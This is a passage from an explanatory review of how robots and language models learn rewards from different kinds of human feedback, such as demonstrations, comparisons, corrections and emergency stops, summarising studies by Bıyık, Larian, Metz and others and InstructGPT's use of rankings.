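The user study relied on a method of choosing questions that often produced two nearly identical paths. It looked for questions whose answer the robot could not predict, and nobody can predict a choice between two equal options. The researchers replaced it with a measure of information gain:

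information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty

Suppose the grid robot assigns equal probability to two penalties for entering a mark, equivalent to 3 or 9 extra moves. If the trainer compares two identical routes, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the trainer's own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If the trainer compares going through the mark with a detour of 6 extra moves, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit. But under either penalty, one route is 3 points better for the trainer, who will pick it about 95% of the time. The trainer's uncertainty is then about 0.28 bits, and the gain is 0.72 bits. In further studies with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found questions chosen this way easier to answer (p < 0.005).

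### One formula for every kind of feedback

To combine demonstrations with comparisons, DemPref needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon and colleagues had provided one in 2020 with reward-rational choice, which extends their formula for demonstrations to other kinds of feedback. The person picks an option c from a set of options, and a function ψ states which route each option stands for. If r is the total reward of a route, then

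P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the person's reliability, as before. The kinds of feedback differ in what the person could have chosen:

| Feedback | The options | The route each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route the person could drive | That route |
| Comparison | Two routes | That route |
| Correction | Every change to the robot's route | The route after the change |
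| Emergency stop | Stop the robot, or let it carry on | Staying where it stopped, or the rest of its route |

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Ratings fit less neatly, because every score refers to the same route.

The value of β matters a great deal when a method combines several kinds of feedback. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their formula for comparisons is equivalent to a β of 1. With these values, if one route is worth 10 points more than another, a person is 1.2 times as likely to demonstrate the better route as the worse one, but about 22,000 times as likely to pick it in a comparison. The robot therefore treats a demonstration as weak evidence and a comparison between clearly different routes as nearly certain.

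### Five answers or unlimited answers

In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues used this formula in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* to measure how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible rewards. They assumed that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features, and that the teacher never errs, which corresponds to an infinite β. Each answer then rules out every reward under which another option would have been better.

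On the grid, let p be the penalty for each move and q the penalty for entering a mark. The start and goal are four moves apart with a mark halfway, so the trainer's best route is the six-move detour. Demonstrating the detour shows that no other route to the goal is better. The four-move route through the mark is no better, so q is at least 2p, and an eight-move detour is no better, so p can't be negative. Comparing the detour with the route through the mark shows only that q is at least 2p.

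The researchers measured the share of possible pairs of weights that remained, counting only pairs inside a circle because only the ratio between the weights matters. In this example, one demonstration leaves about 7% of the pairs and one comparison leaves 50%.

Larian and colleagues found the same pattern on a small grid with two features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed them down the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

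Demonstrations lose their lead because they show only which behaviour is best, and many costs for the mark lead to the same detour. Comparing two bad routes can reveal more. When the mark's true cost is 5, the trainer prefers an eight-move route that avoids the mark (a return of 2) to the route through the mark (1), and prefers the route through the mark to a ten-move route (0). These two answers put q between 4p and 6p, which leaves only about 1% of the pairs.

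The proof for unlimited queries follows almost directly from the definitions. A demonstration is equivalent to a set of comparisons between the best route and the others, so someone who can ask for every comparison learns at least as much as a demonstration would show. The researchers never observed the reversal in practice. Demonstrations left fewer possible rewards at every budget they tried, from 1 to 20 queries, though comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 or 20.

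Those budgets are measured in queries, not time. If a demonstration takes a minute, a person could make 60 to 100 comparisons in the time of five demonstrations, far more than were tested. The program also drew its queries at random, although the grid example shows that two well-chosen comparisons can be worth more than one demonstration.

Even unlimited feedback on one map may leave some rewards undecided, because an agent can't learn the penalty for a mark from feedback on a map without marks. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that first chooses maps that differ in useful ways and then chooses queries on them. They tested it with 50 grids, holding back 10 to check what the agent had learned. With every kind of feedback, the resulting policies made no mistakes that reduced their reward on the held-back grids, while queries spread at random over the maps left errors in every case.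 In a second set of maps, which contained lava, random emergency stops taught the agent more than random comparisons did, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random routes seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

### If the teacher errs or the reward is not linear

The assumption of an error-free teacher favours comparisons between close options. In each of the two comparisons that narrowed the penalty for the mark to between 4 and 6 moves, the options differed by one point. A teacher with β = 1 would answer each correctly 73% of the time, and both correctly 53% of the time. The same teacher would answer the comparison between the detour and the route through the mark correctly 95% of the time, because those options differ by three points, but the answer gives the agent less information.

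A single wrong answer also does more damage than the analysis accounts for. If each answer eliminates reward functions, one wrong answer can eliminate the true one, and later answers can't restore it. A method with a finite β only lowers the true reward's probability after a wrong answer, so correct answers can raise it again. Demonstrations have the same problem, and a clumsy one contradicts the true reward in many states at once.

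A linear reward lets an agent apply what it learns about a mark in one place to every other mark. A neural network that learns from raw images may not generalize this way, so it also matters which states the feedback covers. The analysis also ignores exploration because it assumes the agent can find the best policy for any reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, finding that policy was the difficult part, and demonstrations helped with that as much as with learning the reward.

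### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

In 2025, Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback, using neural networks to model the reward. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two apply to groups of similar states and actions instead of particular clips. A description is a score for one group, and a descriptive preference is a judgment of which of two groups is better. There were ten environments, six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

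The researchers trained each reward model on about 10,000 examples of one kind of feedback, most of them segments of up to 50 steps. They presented demonstrations as preferences too, ranking expert behaviour above random behaviour. They then trained an agent using each reward model.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts, but in others, including the swimming robot, agents did much worse than those trained with the true reward. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, every kind did worse, but performance fell relatively little with comparisons and more with ratings and descriptions.

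Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections predicted the true reward less accurately than the others, but on the humanoid robot, an agent trained on demonstrations still performed nearly as well as the experts. A reward can lead to good behaviour without matching the true one. For example, an exact advantage can serve as a reward.

The researchers then added errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those trained on descriptions remained fairly stable. Models trained on demonstrations were less accurate to begin with, and their accuracy fell less. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between similar segments.

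The study used simple simulations of these errors. For comparisons, the program slightly altered the rewards before choosing, so it mostly reversed pairs with similar rewards and rarely made the obvious mistakes that come from pressing the wrong key. For demonstrations, it added random changes to the recorded states and actions. This doesn't capture how a person who makes a mistake ends up in a different state and has to continue from there.

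Metz and colleagues also trained a policy by behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations, split into about 500,000 state-action pairs. The cloned policy's network had two layers of 32 units, while the agents that learned from rewards had three layers, mostly of 256 units. A difference in performance could therefore come from network size as well as from the method.

The experiments also weren't designed to test whether an agent can surpass its teacher. The segments came from the experts at different stages of their training, so the reward models were trained on nothing better than expert behaviour. The researchers did not expect agents to outperform the experts easily, and in most cases the agents did not outperform them.

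### Writing answers and judging them

Developers of language models face a similar choice between preference training and supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning in which the model learns to predict each token of answers written by people. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) combined the two. Contractors first wrote answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model produced. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to maximise its scores. Human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

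A written answer contains much more information than a ranking, but much of it concerns wording. Supervised fine-tuning treats the writer's exact words as correct, so an equally good phrasing counts as an error. It also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. In the study by Wu and colleagues, writing an answer took more than twice as long as marking or comparing answers. As with the robot arm, someone who can't write a good answer may still recognise one.

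It is less obvious why reinforcement learning should help, since it collects no new human judgements. Direct preference optimisation can fit the policy to the same labels without a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, as Uesato and colleagues suspected for steps in maths problems. A set of comparisons might then be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy, and the reward model could score unlabelled answers to train the policy further.

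### Which method suits which conditions

Some of the evidence for using feedback when a person lacks skill at the task comes from studies with real people, but almost all the evidence on how much information each kind of feedback provides comes from simulations and mathematical proofs.

| Condition | What it favours | Evidence | People or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls are hard to use | One demonstration, then comparisons | Bıyık and colleagues | 15 people with a real robot arm |
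| Judging an answer is much quicker than producing one | Marks or comparisons | Wu and colleagues | People working on long written answers |
| The robot can practise, and an operator can step in | Takeovers with reinforcement learning | Iavorskaia and colleagues | People with a real robot; imitation did better than HIL-SERL on the cable tasks |
| The agent rarely finds anything worth rewarding by itself | Demonstrations, then preference labels | Ibarz and colleagues | Recorded expert play; mostly scripted labels |
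| Demonstrations are poor, but someone can rank them | Learning a reward from the ranking | Brown and colleagues | Simulation in the robot tests |
| The teacher is skilled and can answer only a few queries | Demonstrations | Larian and colleagues | Simulation with an error-free teacher |
| The teacher can answer any number of comparisons correctly | Comparisons | Larian and colleagues | Proof only |
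| Someone can score whole types of situation | Descriptions | Metz and colleagues | Simulation |
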